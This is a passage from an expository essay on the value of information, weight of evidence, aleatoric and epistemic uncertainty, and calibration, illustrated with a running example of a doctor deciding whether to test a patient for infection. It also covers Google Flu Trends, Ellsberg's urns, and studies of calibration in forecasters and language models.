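Another exception arises if a person has no single probability for something. Bradley and Steele describe two urns, X and Y, each holding ten marbles. Between them, the urns hold ten black marbles and ten white ones, but nobody knows how many of each colour are in each urn. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from, and a bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The overall chance of black is 50%, so the bet has an expected gain of 1.

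Suppose the person can find out for free which urn the coin selected. The chance of black is then the share of black marbles in that urn, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Some philosophers think a reasonable person should then hold the whole range of probabilities rather than pick one. The expected result of the bet now ranges from a loss of 1 to a gain of 3. A cautious person who judges each option by its worst expected result will refuse the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this, the person would pay up to 1 not to be told which urn it was.

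This result is uncomfortable because the name of the urn is no use to anyone, and a sensible person would ignore it. Bradley and Steele partly blame the cautious rule. They favour a more permissive one, under which a person with a range of probabilities may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, offers a different defence, arguing that such people still value evidence in the sense that they treat their better-informed selves as experts. But a person can regard a future self as an expert and still pay to prevent that self from learning something, so this defence doesn't solve the practical problem.

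Attitudes to risk can also make people prefer not to have information. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a ticket that pays $5 million on the numbers 2 to 11, $1 million on 12 to 100, and nothing on 1. Most people would also rather have a ticket that pays $5 million on 2 to 11 and nothing otherwise than one that pays $1 million on 1 to 11 and nothing otherwise. But if they learned that the number was 11 or lower, the two choices would become the same, so in at least one of them they would become willing to take the option they now reject. Ahmed and Salow conclude that people with these preferences will sometimes prefer not to know. The lottery preferences are inconsistent with standard expected-loss reasoning, though some decision theorists think them reasonable.

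Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing the advice to look first with a safer principle, which is to make one's action depend on the true answer to a question whenever this is free. With a test available, a doctor whose patient has a 20% chance of infection has four policies, which have these expected losses:

- Treat whatever the result: 10
- Wait whatever the result: 20
- Treat only if the result is positive: 4.6
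- Treat only if the result is negative: 25.4

The first two policies were available without the test, so adding the others cannot make the best available policy worse. Nobody has to learn the test result to get this benefit, since a machine that released the drug only after a positive result would achieve the same 4.6. This principle suits trained models well because their outputs can depend on their inputs whether or not they have beliefs.

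### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information, can be more accurate than methods that use all of it. They call this a less-is-more effect. The best-known rule of this kind is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* as a model of how people make inferences with limited time and knowledge.

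Take-the-best is a way of judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. A doctor could use it to decide which of two patients is more likely to be infected. Suppose the doctor knows of three cues: recent travel, fever and a cough. The doctor then proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the cues by how often each has pointed to the right patient, counting only pairs of patients who differed on it. Say that travel was right in 90% of such pairs, fever in 80% and a cough in 60%.
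2. Compare the two patients on the highest-ranked cue. If only one of them has travelled, choose that patient and stop.
3. If they are the same on that cue, move to the next one and compare them again.
4. If they are the same on every cue, guess.

For example, if Anna has travelled but has no symptoms, and Ben has a fever and a cough but has not travelled, the doctor picks Anna without looking at the symptoms. A method that added up all the evidence might pick Ben. With take-the-best, several weaker cues can never outweigh a stronger one, which is a defect if the weaker cues are independent and nearly as reliable.

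### Last week's flu

Leaving information out can improve a forecast. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were due to flu. Its developers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries. The system failed to predict the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and after Google raised the number of variables to about 160, it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut it down in 2015.

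Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's system with the simple rule of predicting that this week's share of visits will equal last week's official figure. Over all the weeks from March 2007 to August 2015 with Google estimates, the simple rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's system by 0.38.

The simple rule's advantage is a little smaller than these figures suggest, because the main comparison used the health authorities' final revised reports, which a forecaster would not have had at the time. With the initial reports, the average errors were 0.27 points for the simple rule and 0.42 for Google. A formula that adjusted last week's figure using two numbers estimated from past data did slightly better than the simple rule, at 0.24. The original 45 search variables also did not include last week's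 official figure, so the comparison does not purely test less information against more. Forecasts that combined Google's estimates with official figures had smaller errors than forecasts based on official figures alone, so Google's estimates did contain useful information.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues explain the result partly by overfitting, which happens when a model adapts to accidental features of past cases that will not recur. A search through 50 million queries for those that rise and fall with flu will find some that match by coincidence. Searches for ski boots, for example, might also peak every winter. A model that relied on them would fit the past very well but miss a summer outbreak, and it was in summer that Google's system underestimated swine flu. The simple rule cannot overfit, and it catches up with any outbreak within a week. News reports about flu may also have led healthy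 people to search for symptoms out of curiosity, and such searches can cause errors even in a model that has learned the past correctly.

### Why ignoring age can help

Overfitting can make it better to ignore relevant information, such as a patient's age. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's patients are infected, but the true rate among patients over ninety is 30%. The hospital has only twelve records of people that old. If it estimates their rate from those records alone, the estimate will be right on average but typically wrong by about 13 percentage points, because such a small sample can easily include too many infected people or too few. If the hospital ignores age and uses 20% for everyone, its estimate for patients over ninety will be wrong by exactly 10 points, so ignoring age is better. With a hundred records, the typical error of the separate estimate falls to about 5 points, and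 ignoring age becomes the worse choice.

Statisticians call a consistent error like the 10 points bias, and the scatter of estimates from different samples variance. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, plus any noise in the outcomes themselves. A simple rule has some bias but less variance, and Gigerenzer and Brighton think that human minds benefit from the same tradeoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* cautions that this sum holds only for squared errors. If every mistake counts equally, however large, bias and variance combine differently, so the argument for biased rules does not automatically apply to every decision.

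The hospital did better without the twelve free records, but this does not contradict Good's theorem, because the hospital could have done better still by combining the two estimates. If it gives the records a weight of 36% and the general rate a weight of 64%, its typical error falls to about 8 points. To choose good weights, the hospital needs some idea in advance of how much very old patients are likely to differ from others, and a Bayesian's prior provides that. Good's theorem applies to someone who updates a suitable prior on the records, not to someone who discards the general rate and relies on the twelve records alone.

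Wheeler reports that Bayesians usually explain away apparent exceptions to Good's theorem by pointing to hidden burdens of learning, such as time and effort. On this account, a person who uses take-the-best is avoiding those burdens, and the theorem still holds once they are included. Wheeler thinks this reply is incomplete because, in games and for people with a range of probabilities, information can do harm even if it is no burden to use. He hopes that psychologists will draw on these results, but he does not use them to explain take-the-best. Neither account fits the flu forecasts very well, because Google could process the searches cheaply and its problem was not a range of probabilities. A simpler explanation is that fitting a formula to past data is not the same as updating by Bayes' rule, so the theorem did not guarantee that the extra data would help.

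### Choosing what a model sees

Developers face the same choice when they decide which inputs to give a model. Suppose a hospital has 300 patient records with 200 laboratory measurements in each. A flexible model could find combinations of measurements that match the infections in those records by chance, and would then do badly on new patients. *JUCAL*'s warning about extra features applies here. The developers might do better to keep only the five measurements that doctors already trust, or to keep all 200 and penalise the model during training for relying heavily on any of them. The penalty resembles giving the general rate a large weight in the example of patients over ninety. With 30,000 records, many of the other 195 measurements might be worth including.

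In principle, a measurement that is worth nothing to a Bayesian can make a trained model worse, because training does not guarantee that the model will use its inputs as Bayes' rule requires. The doctor who treats everyone with a positive result has the same problem. Developers therefore cannot rely on Good's theorem to show that adding another input is safe. They can train one version of the model with the input and one without it, then compare the average losses on patients whose records were in neither version's training data. If the version with the extra measurement has the higher loss, the measurement has a negative value for that model, even if a better-trained model or a doctor could use it well.

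## How much evidence lies behind a probability

A hospital that estimates a 20% infection rate from ten records gives the doctor the same figure as one that estimates it from 10,000, and the table of losses favours treatment in both cases. Most people would still trust the estimate from 10,000 records more. Charles Sanders Peirce, a nineteenth-century American philosopher, illustrated the difference with a bag of red and black beans in an unknown proportion. In the version in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (Peden, 2018), one sample from the bag has 1,000 beans and another has two, and half of each sample is red. Both samples suggest that half the beans in the bag are red, but the larger one seems to justify more confidence. Peirce concluded, in a remark that Halldén quotes in *Weight of Evidence*, that describing a state of belief takes two numbers,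 one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it.

The economist John Maynard Keynes called this second quantity the weight of an argument in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). It is the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. A forecast of calm weather lowers the probability of wind tomorrow but increases the weight. Likewise, when the doctor found that the patient had no fever, the probability of infection fell from 20% to 3.4% and its weight rose.

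### Balance, weight and specificity

The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), divides the matter further:

- The balance of the evidence is how strongly it favours a claim over its denial.
- The weight of the evidence is how much relevant evidence there is.
- The specificity of the evidence is how sharply it distinguishes the claim from its alternatives. Unspecific evidence is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

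Several philosophers dispute Keynes's assumption that relevant new evidence always adds weight. In one of Peden's examples, you know that someone will draw a ticket from an urn of 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones, so the probability of blue is 10%. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is somewhere between 20% and 100%. You know more than before, but you can no longer give a precise probability. Brian Weatherson makes the same point about poker. Before the game, the chance that an opponent holds a straight flush is exactly 40 in 2,598,960, but her expression and history of bluffing may leave you with only a vague idea of that chance.

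Peden defends Henry Kyburg's measure of weight, which allows probabilities to be intervals. If the evidence supports a probability between x and y, the weight is 1 − (y − x). In the ticket example, the weight falls from 1 to 0.2. The measure also gives sensible results for Peirce's beans. With 95% margins of error, the sample of 1,000 puts the share of red beans between about 47% and 53%, for a weight of 0.94, while the sample of two allows almost any share and has a weight of about 0.03. But Joyce's terms describe the ticket example better. The evidence grew in amount and became less specific, and calling the result a loss of weight hides the growth in amount.

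### How far one more observation moves the estimate

Weight also affects how stable a probability is. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is unknown, and every value from 0 to 100% seems equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule gives the next toss a (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) chance of heads. Before any tosses that chance is 1/2, and a single head raises it to 2/3.

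A person who already knows more about the coin might start from a Beta(50,50) prior, which is what someone with a uniform prior would have after seeing 49 heads and 49 tails. The chance of heads is again 1/2, but one more head raises it only to 51/101, or about 0.505. The same formula works for beans if each bean drawn goes back in the bag.

| Evidence so far | Probability of heads or red | After one more head or red bean |
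|---|---|---|
| None, with a uniform prior | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Two beans, one of them red | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 beans, 500 of them red | 0.5 | 0.5005 |

A probability may be stable against one kind of evidence and not against another. If a 20% chance of infection rests on 10,000 records, another record will hardly change it, but the laboratory test will raise it to 69% or lower it to 2.7%. The hospital has a great deal of evidence about patients in general but very little about this one. Halldén describes a district attorney who has ordered an arrest and still has twenty witnesses to interview, any of whom might provide an alibi. The district attorney wants to know how likely the suspect is to be guilty and how likely the interviews are to change that estimate.

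### The stopping problem

Keynes thought that when we know little and could learn more, the best course is often to learn more. But at some point further inquiry is no longer worth the trouble, and he saw no evident principle for finding that point.

The weight of the evidence alone cannot determine whether to gather more. The doctor with 10,000 records has a heavily supported estimate of 20% and should still order the test if its price is below 5.4. Suppose another hospital has seen only three patients like this one, two of whom were infected. With a uniform prior, the chance of infection is 3/5, or 60%. This estimate has little weight, but it would take 25 uninfected patients in a row to lower it to 3/30, the 10% threshold for treatment. The doctor can treat now because a few more records would not change the decision.

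A better rule, based on the value of information, is to stop looking when no further information, alone or in combination, is worth obtaining. But to apply this rule, the doctor has to know what there is to find out and how likely each result is. A doctor who has never thought of asking about travel cannot put a value on the answer.

In *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence*, Feduzi argues that people often decide when to stop gathering information by judging how complete it is, as Keynes advised, and that this requires some estimate of their "relevant ignorance", or unknown unknowns. A doctor might go through the usual questions about an infection and see how many remain unanswered. Feduzi accepts that this offers no rational principle for when to stop. The judgement also depends on which questions are asked, so if the usual ones leave out travel, the doctor's information will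 look complete when it is not.

### Weight in machine learning

Machine learning researchers similarly distinguish epistemic (reducible) from aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best estimate but be very unsure of it for lack of data. The first forecast has mostly aleatoric uncertainty, and the second also has a good deal of epistemic uncertainty.

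To put numbers on the two kinds, researchers often use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50%, 0.72 bits at 20%, and zero when the answer is certain. Developers can train several models on the same records, for instance from different random starting points, and give each the same new case. They then calculate:

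- total uncertainty, the entropy of the models' average probability
- aleatoric uncertainty, the average of the models' separate entropies
- epistemic uncertainty, the total minus the aleatoric part

| The two models' probabilities | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0% and 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

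*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone will need a cast. A prediction of 50% may mean that the scan is ambiguous, or that the model cannot distinguish between two diagnoses, one that clearly calls for a cast and one that clearly does not. More training data might resolve the uncertainty only in the second case.

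### Whether the split is in the world

The split between "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty depends on the model's inputs, although the labels can suggest that the first kind is in the world and the second is in the model. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients have returned from a certain region, and that 60% of them are infected, compared with 10% of the other 800. The overall rate is then 20%. Without travel as an input, a model will converge on 20% for everyone, however many records it gets, and its 0.72 bits of uncertainty will count as aleatoric. If the hospital adds travel to its forms, the average uncertainty falls to 0.57 bits, so 0.15 bits had counted as aleatoric only because travel was not recorded.

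The split also depends on which rules the model can choose among. A program that can consider only fair coins has no epistemic uncertainty about the next toss, while one that can consider coins of any bias starts with a lot. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs et al., 2022) points out that most methods have settings that directly affect how much epistemic uncertainty they report, so the figure is largely arbitrary.

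Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think researchers should give up the two-part view because they have attached too many different quantities to it. They instead define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This equals the variance if the loss is the squared error of a numerical guess, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. For the doctor, treatment is the best action at both a 20% and a 60% chance of infection, and its expected loss is 10 in each case, so the uncertainty is the same even though the entropies differ.

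How much of that uncertainty is reducible depends on the losses, how the decision-maker learns from data, and how the data are gathered. For a doctor who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected reduction in uncertainty from a test equals the test's value, which is 5.4 for the 90% test at a 20% chance of infection. Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to estimate the effect of a realistic amount of new data, rather than split uncertainty into the part that infinite data would remove and the part that would remain.

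They also checked the entropy formula on models simple enough to show the effect of unlimited data. With few observations, the epistemic term could be a very poor estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. It has still proved useful for choosing which examples to label next, and works better than total entropy for that purpose. They explain that the term tracks how much the next observation will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters better than it tracks the long-run change in predictions. This seems plausible, though they do not claim that it holds in every setting.

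*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves by example that two standard accounts of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Someone tosses a fair coin once and hides it. All the training cases come from group A, where each outcome is a separate coin toss. The model has to predict a case from group B, where every outcome matches the hidden coin. The entropy formula, applied to the two possible states of the hidden coin, classifies all of the uncertainty as epistemic. The common definition counts only uncertainty that more training data would remove, so it classifies none of it as epistemic, because cases from group A reveal nothing about the hidden coin. The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the usual source would reduce and a part that only a different source would reduce.

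New information can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins separately and hides both. Seeing the first would not help predict the second, so relative to the first coin, the uncertainty about the second is aleatoric. If someone then reports that the coins match, the chance that the second is heads is still 50%, but looking at the first would settle it, so the same uncertainty is now epistemic. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the labels describe fixed portions of a model's ignorance, but it fits a definition based on what a particular observation would reveal.

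Disagreement between separately trained models can also be a misleading measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows that training can make all the models converge on the same prediction without changing the epistemic uncertainty. In one experiment, their disagreement fell by a factor of about a thousand while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same. Agreement between such models therefore adds little support for their prediction.

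### What one output probability leaves out

A single output of 50% cannot show how much evidence lies behind it, because any amount of evidence could produce that number. A low probability from a language model is ambiguous in another way. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for information about a certain digit of π. The model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it does not know the digit, or because it knows the digit is 7 but could say many other true things, such as that the digit is odd.

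Developers could ask the model for a second output that describes how unsure it is of the first, but it is hard to train the model to report this honestly. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with a 25% chance of heads and the other with a 75% chance. If the model cannot tell them apart, an honest report would be "25% or 75%, equally likely". If developers score the average of the two probabilities against a single toss, this report gets the same score as "certainly 50%", so training does not favour it. If they score each probability and average the scores, the honest report has an expected loss of 1.21 bits and the false one has a loss of 1 bit, so training favours the false one. Bengs and colleagues examined this general approach, and the same group later extended the analysis. Johnson and colleagues summarise the results as showing that many such methods do not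 reward faithful reports of uncertainty.

### Learning from pairs

Two tosses of the same coin contain information that one toss does not. If the chance of heads is p, two tosses match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 1/2 for a coin known to be fair. If every bias is equally likely, it averages 2/3, because the second toss has a 2/3 chance of landing the same way as the first. For the bag with the two kinds of coin, it averages 5/8. The chance of heads on a single toss is 50% in all three cases.

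Johnson and colleagues turn this into a method of training. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict both, letting it see the first answer before it predicts the second. They call this cheating. A model that already knows how likely each answer is gains nothing from a look at the first, just as someone who knows a coin is fair learns nothing from a toss. The amount by which the model changes its prediction therefore shows how much it did not know. For a given answer they calculate

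probability of the answer × (probability after seeing the same answer − probability of the answer)

For the coin of unknown bias, this is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, the variance of the coin's true chance of heads around 50%. For a coin known to be fair, it is zero. Johnson and colleagues prove that the calculation is right on average if the model's predictions about pairs match how often those pairs occur, a form of calibration. They make no assumption about how the answers arise.

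Their main experiment used small images, some of them ambiguous, each labelled by more than 50 people. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label. The gap between estimated uncertainty and actual squared error was 0.018 for a network trained on pairs and 0.039 for a set of eight ordinary networks. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each image and adding more classes. The eight networks' actual error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but their estimated uncertainty stayed at 0.014. For the network trained on pairs, estimated uncertainty was 0.134 and actual error was 0.154. It predicted the labels no better than the eight networks, but its uncertainty estimates were a much better guide to its likely error.

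Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π. Filtering its answers by how much it cheated kept more answers, with a lower rate of false statements, than other common filters did. For some malformed answers, however, the model's confidence score was about 10,000, when it should be at most 1. The model had only 19 million parameters and a narrow task, so the experiment shows that the method can work for text, but not how reliable it would be in a large general-purpose model.

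Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from pairs to any number of answers. In their X-ray example, two doctors independently judge each scan. If every scan is ambiguous, the doctors disagree half the time, but if every scan is clear to a doctor and only the model is confused, the doctors always agree. Two judgements per scan are enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities, and more judgements give more information about their distribution. With enough judgements per scan, the model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is right on average across all scans with the same prediction.

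The method needs repeated answers, but a health outcome happens only once per patient, as Ahdritz and colleagues note. A hospital can ask two doctors whether a patient looks infected, but they may agree because they trained together and make the same mistakes. If they disagree about a scan, the method counts it as ambiguous, even if a sharper scan would have settled the matter.

### Ellsberg's urns

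People usually treat two equal probabilities differently if one has more evidence behind it. Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns in 1961, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives a later version by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also holds 100 red and black balls, but people are not told how many of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100, and a wrong one pays nothing. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on but prefer the urn with known contents, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

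Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn seems to think the chance of red from the unknown urn is below 50%. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they seem to think the chance of black from the unknown urn is below 50% too. But the two chances have to add up to 100%, so no single set of probabilities can explain both preferences.

Einhorn and Hogarth suggest that people start from a probability p and adjust it to p + θ(1 − p − p^β), where θ is the amount of ambiguity and β is the person's attitude to it. If θ is 0.2 and β is 0.5, a probability of 50% becomes about 46%. Red and black then add up to only 92%, so a bet on either color looks better with the known urn. With the same settings, a 10% chance becomes 22%, so under this formula people don't always dislike unclear odds.

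Ambiguity aversion is hard to justify for a single bet at these odds. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, pointed out that a person can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which makes the chance of winning from the unknown urn exactly 50%, whatever it contains. Leonard Savage, following Max Woodbury, thought that doubts about a probability could in general be averaged into a single probability. Halldén objects that such doubts often bring in new information. If a surgeon says that 1% of patients die in an operation and then adds that the local team has never performed it, the patient should revise the 1% rather than average over it. Someone offered the unknown urn might similarly wonder who filled it and why, but with Raiffa's coin toss the answer doesn't affect the chance of winning.

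The unknown urn is better if the person bets twice on the same urn, seeing the first ball and putting it back before the second bet. With the known urn, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, for an average total of $100. With the unknown urn, if every mixture is equally likely, the second ball matches the first about 67% of the time, so the person can bet on the colour that came up first and expect about $117 in total. The estimate with little weight is worth more here because the person can improve it before the second bet.

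Recent evidence suggests that people's choices are more orderly than Ellsberg's example implies. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested whether each person's choices were consistent with expected-utility reasoning, which is expected-loss reasoning stated in terms of gains. The choices were as consistent with it when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known. Other theories, including ones that use a range of probabilities, had more scope to explain choices when the probabilities were unknown, and people differed a great deal. Ambiguity aversion may therefore be common in Ellsberg's problem without accurately describing how most people handle uncertainty.

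Language models also show this preference, at least when the choice is explicit. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered several fairly small models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, a choice between a known 50/50 gamble and an urn with unknown odds. Most chose the known gamble almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One of the two techniques used to steer the models towards sadness reduced this preference in two of them, so the preference is not a fixed response to the odds. Ellsberg's problem appears in many textbooks, and a model may have learned which answer usually follows it. A more informative test would leave out the word "unknown" and check whether a model treats two records with the same success rate differently when one covers two trials and the other 1,000.

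## Calibrated confidence in models and people

A doctor who sees a 20% chance of infection on a screen cannot tell how much evidence it is based on, but the hospital can compare many such figures with what happened to the patients. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews studies that made this comparison for people's judgements. It calls a person calibrated if, in the long run, the proportion of claims that are true equals the probability the person gave them. If only 70% of the claims given 80% are true, the person is overconfident, and if 95% are true, the person is underconfident. The same definition works for models. One infected patient does not show that a figure of 20% was wrong, because one in five patients given that figure will be infected if the model is calibrated.

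### Measuring calibration

Suppose a hospital compares its model's figures for 1,000 patients with their later laboratory results:

| Model's probability | Patients | Infected | Share infected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 60 | 12% | 7 points |
| 25% | 400 | 80 | 20% | 5 points |
| 75% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 15 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each group:

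ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |average probability in group − share true in group|

Here it is 0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 7 percentage points.

Real models produce many different probabilities, so researchers first sort them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that the result is sensitive to the choice of bins. If the hospital put its first two groups in one bin, the model's underestimates for one group would partly cancel its overestimates for the other, and the ECE would fall to 3 points. With a single bin for everyone, the ECE would be zero, because the model's average probability and the overall infection rate are both 20%.

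### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does not need bins. Let p be the model's predicted probability that a patient is infected, and let y be 1 if the patient is infected and 0 if not. The score is the average of (p − y)² over all patients, so lower is better. The hospital's model scores 0.1465.

A forecaster cannot expect to improve this score by misreporting. If you believe the chance of rain is p but report q, your expected score is

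p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The expected score is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. A simple count of right answers is not proper, because it gives a forecaster no reason to admit doubt.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is c(1 − c), where c is the overall rate, which the forecaster can't control. Reliability is the average squared gap between each probability and the share of cases given that probability that came true, so a lower figure is better, despite its name. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share and the overall rate. It is high when the forecaster separates the cases that come true from those that don't.

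| Forecasts for the 1,000 patients | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's model | 0.16 | 0.0057 | 0.0192 | 0.1465 |
| The same model, corrected | 0.16 | 0 | 0.0192 | 0.1408 |
| 20% for everyone | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1% for everyone | 0.16 | 0.0361 | 0 | 0.1961 |

The hospital can correct its model by replacing 5% with 12%, 25% with 20% and 75% with 60%. This requires past results but no new information about the current patient, and it does not change the resolution.

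### Calibration and the value of a test

A model that gives every patient 20% is perfectly calibrated if 20% of them are infected, but it cannot help the doctor choose whom to test. In the earlier travel example, 60% of the 200 travellers are infected and 10% of the other 800. The laboratory test is worth nothing for the travellers and 7.2 for each of the others. If the model gives everyone 20%, the doctor will test them all, and the average loss will be 4.6. A model that distinguished the two groups would let the doctor treat the travellers at once and test only the others, which would lower the average loss to 4.24 and save 200 tests. The hospital could discover the problem by checking calibration among travellers alone, but only if it had recorded who had travelled.

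A badly calibrated model can lead the doctor to reject a valuable test. If the model gives every patient 1%, the doctor will again calculate that the test is worth nothing, and will wait. The doctor will expect an average loss of 1, but the actual average will be 20, compared with 4.6 had the doctor known the true rate and ordered the test. A doctor needs calibrated probabilities to judge what information is worth, but calibration alone will not show which patients the model has too little information about.

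A better Brier score does not guarantee better decisions either. The hospital's uncorrected model scores better than a forecast of 20% for everyone. But if no test is available and the doctor relies on the model, the 500 patients at 5% will go untreated. The 60 infected patients among them will bring a loss of 6,000, compared with 5,000 for treating all 500. The average loss over all 1,000 patients is 11, compared with 10 for a doctor who assumes 20% for everyone. The 7-point gap between the predicted 5% and the actual 12% changes the decision because the treatment threshold is 10%. The larger gap, between 75% and 60%, doesn't affect treatment because both figures are above that threshold.

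### Overconfident people and calibrated forecasters

Most people are overconfident in most of the tasks that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed. In a 1962 study by Stuart Oskamp, participants used men's personality test results to judge whether each man had entered hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. Psychology undergraduates were right 70% of the time, but their average confidence was 78%. The bias was larger when people estimated quantities. In the studies reviewed, when people gave ranges that should have contained the true value with 98% probability, 20 to 50% of true values fell outside the ranges, rather than the expected 2% or so.

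People can also be underconfident. On the easy personality profiles, Oskamp's participants were right 87% of the time but only 83% confident. Psychologists use the term "hard–easy effect" for overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. The choice of questions can also exaggerate overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of a misleading question about whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If a study asks many people a few questions and several of them are misleading, nearly everyone will look overconfident.

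Weather forecasters have a much better record. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions he had graded by confidence. Those he considered almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, and those he considered doubtful came true 78.7% of the time. By 1967–68, the United States Weather Bureau's probabilities of rain for the period just ahead differed from the actual frequency by an average of only 3 percentage points.

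Bickel, Floehr and Kim examined about 1.4 million later rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011). In the cooler half of the year, next-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.090, compared with 0.170 for always forecasting the average frequency of rain. Most of the probabilities they checked still failed a strict calibration test, but with so many forecasts, even a small gap between forecast and observed frequencies will fail such a test. Resolution affected the score about ten times as much as miscalibration did.

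In the same data, the Weather Service's forecasters handled having less information well. They knew less about the weather three days ahead than about the next day's, and their three-day forecasts stayed closer to the average frequency of rain. These forecasts had lower resolution, but Bickel and colleagues found that calibration hardly depended on how far ahead the forecast was. The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, by contrast, came from computer systems without adjustment by human forecasters. In the warmer months they were more spread out than its next-day forecasts, and they did worse than always forecasting the average.

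Fast feedback probably explains part of the forecasters' success, because they find out the next day whether it rained. A 1958 experiment by Joe and Pauline Adams supports this. Participants judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and after each session 14 of them saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy. By the fifth session, their average calibration error had fallen by 48%, while that of six people without this feedback had risen by 36%. But forecasters also have the advantage of predicting the same kind of event every day and knowing roughly how often it happens.

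*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) also gives a theoretical reason why feedback helps. It concludes that people should always expect their own probabilities to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next judgement. Without feedback, they should expect this only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a doctor thinks this winter's infection rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, and so gives each patient a 20% chance of infection. If the doctor does this for 1,000 patients without seeing any results, the share infected will be near 10% or 30%, so the doctor can predict being miscalibrated but not in which direction. Laboratory results would soon show which rate was correct. A long run of overconfident judgements may therefore come from one mistaken assumption that many cases share.

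### Confidence in language models

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks, the kind of program that includes language models, were becoming worse calibrated even as they made fewer errors. The paper's remedy was temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's probabilities with one number chosen on examples kept out of training. That number, the temperature, is the same setting that flattens or sharpens a language model's word probabilities. Adjusting it leaves the most probable answer unchanged.

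In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could express calibrated confidence when suitably prompted. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's word probabilities were well calibrated before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and less so afterwards. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible reason. If the people who rate a model's responses prefer confident ones, training on their ratings may make the model express more confidence.

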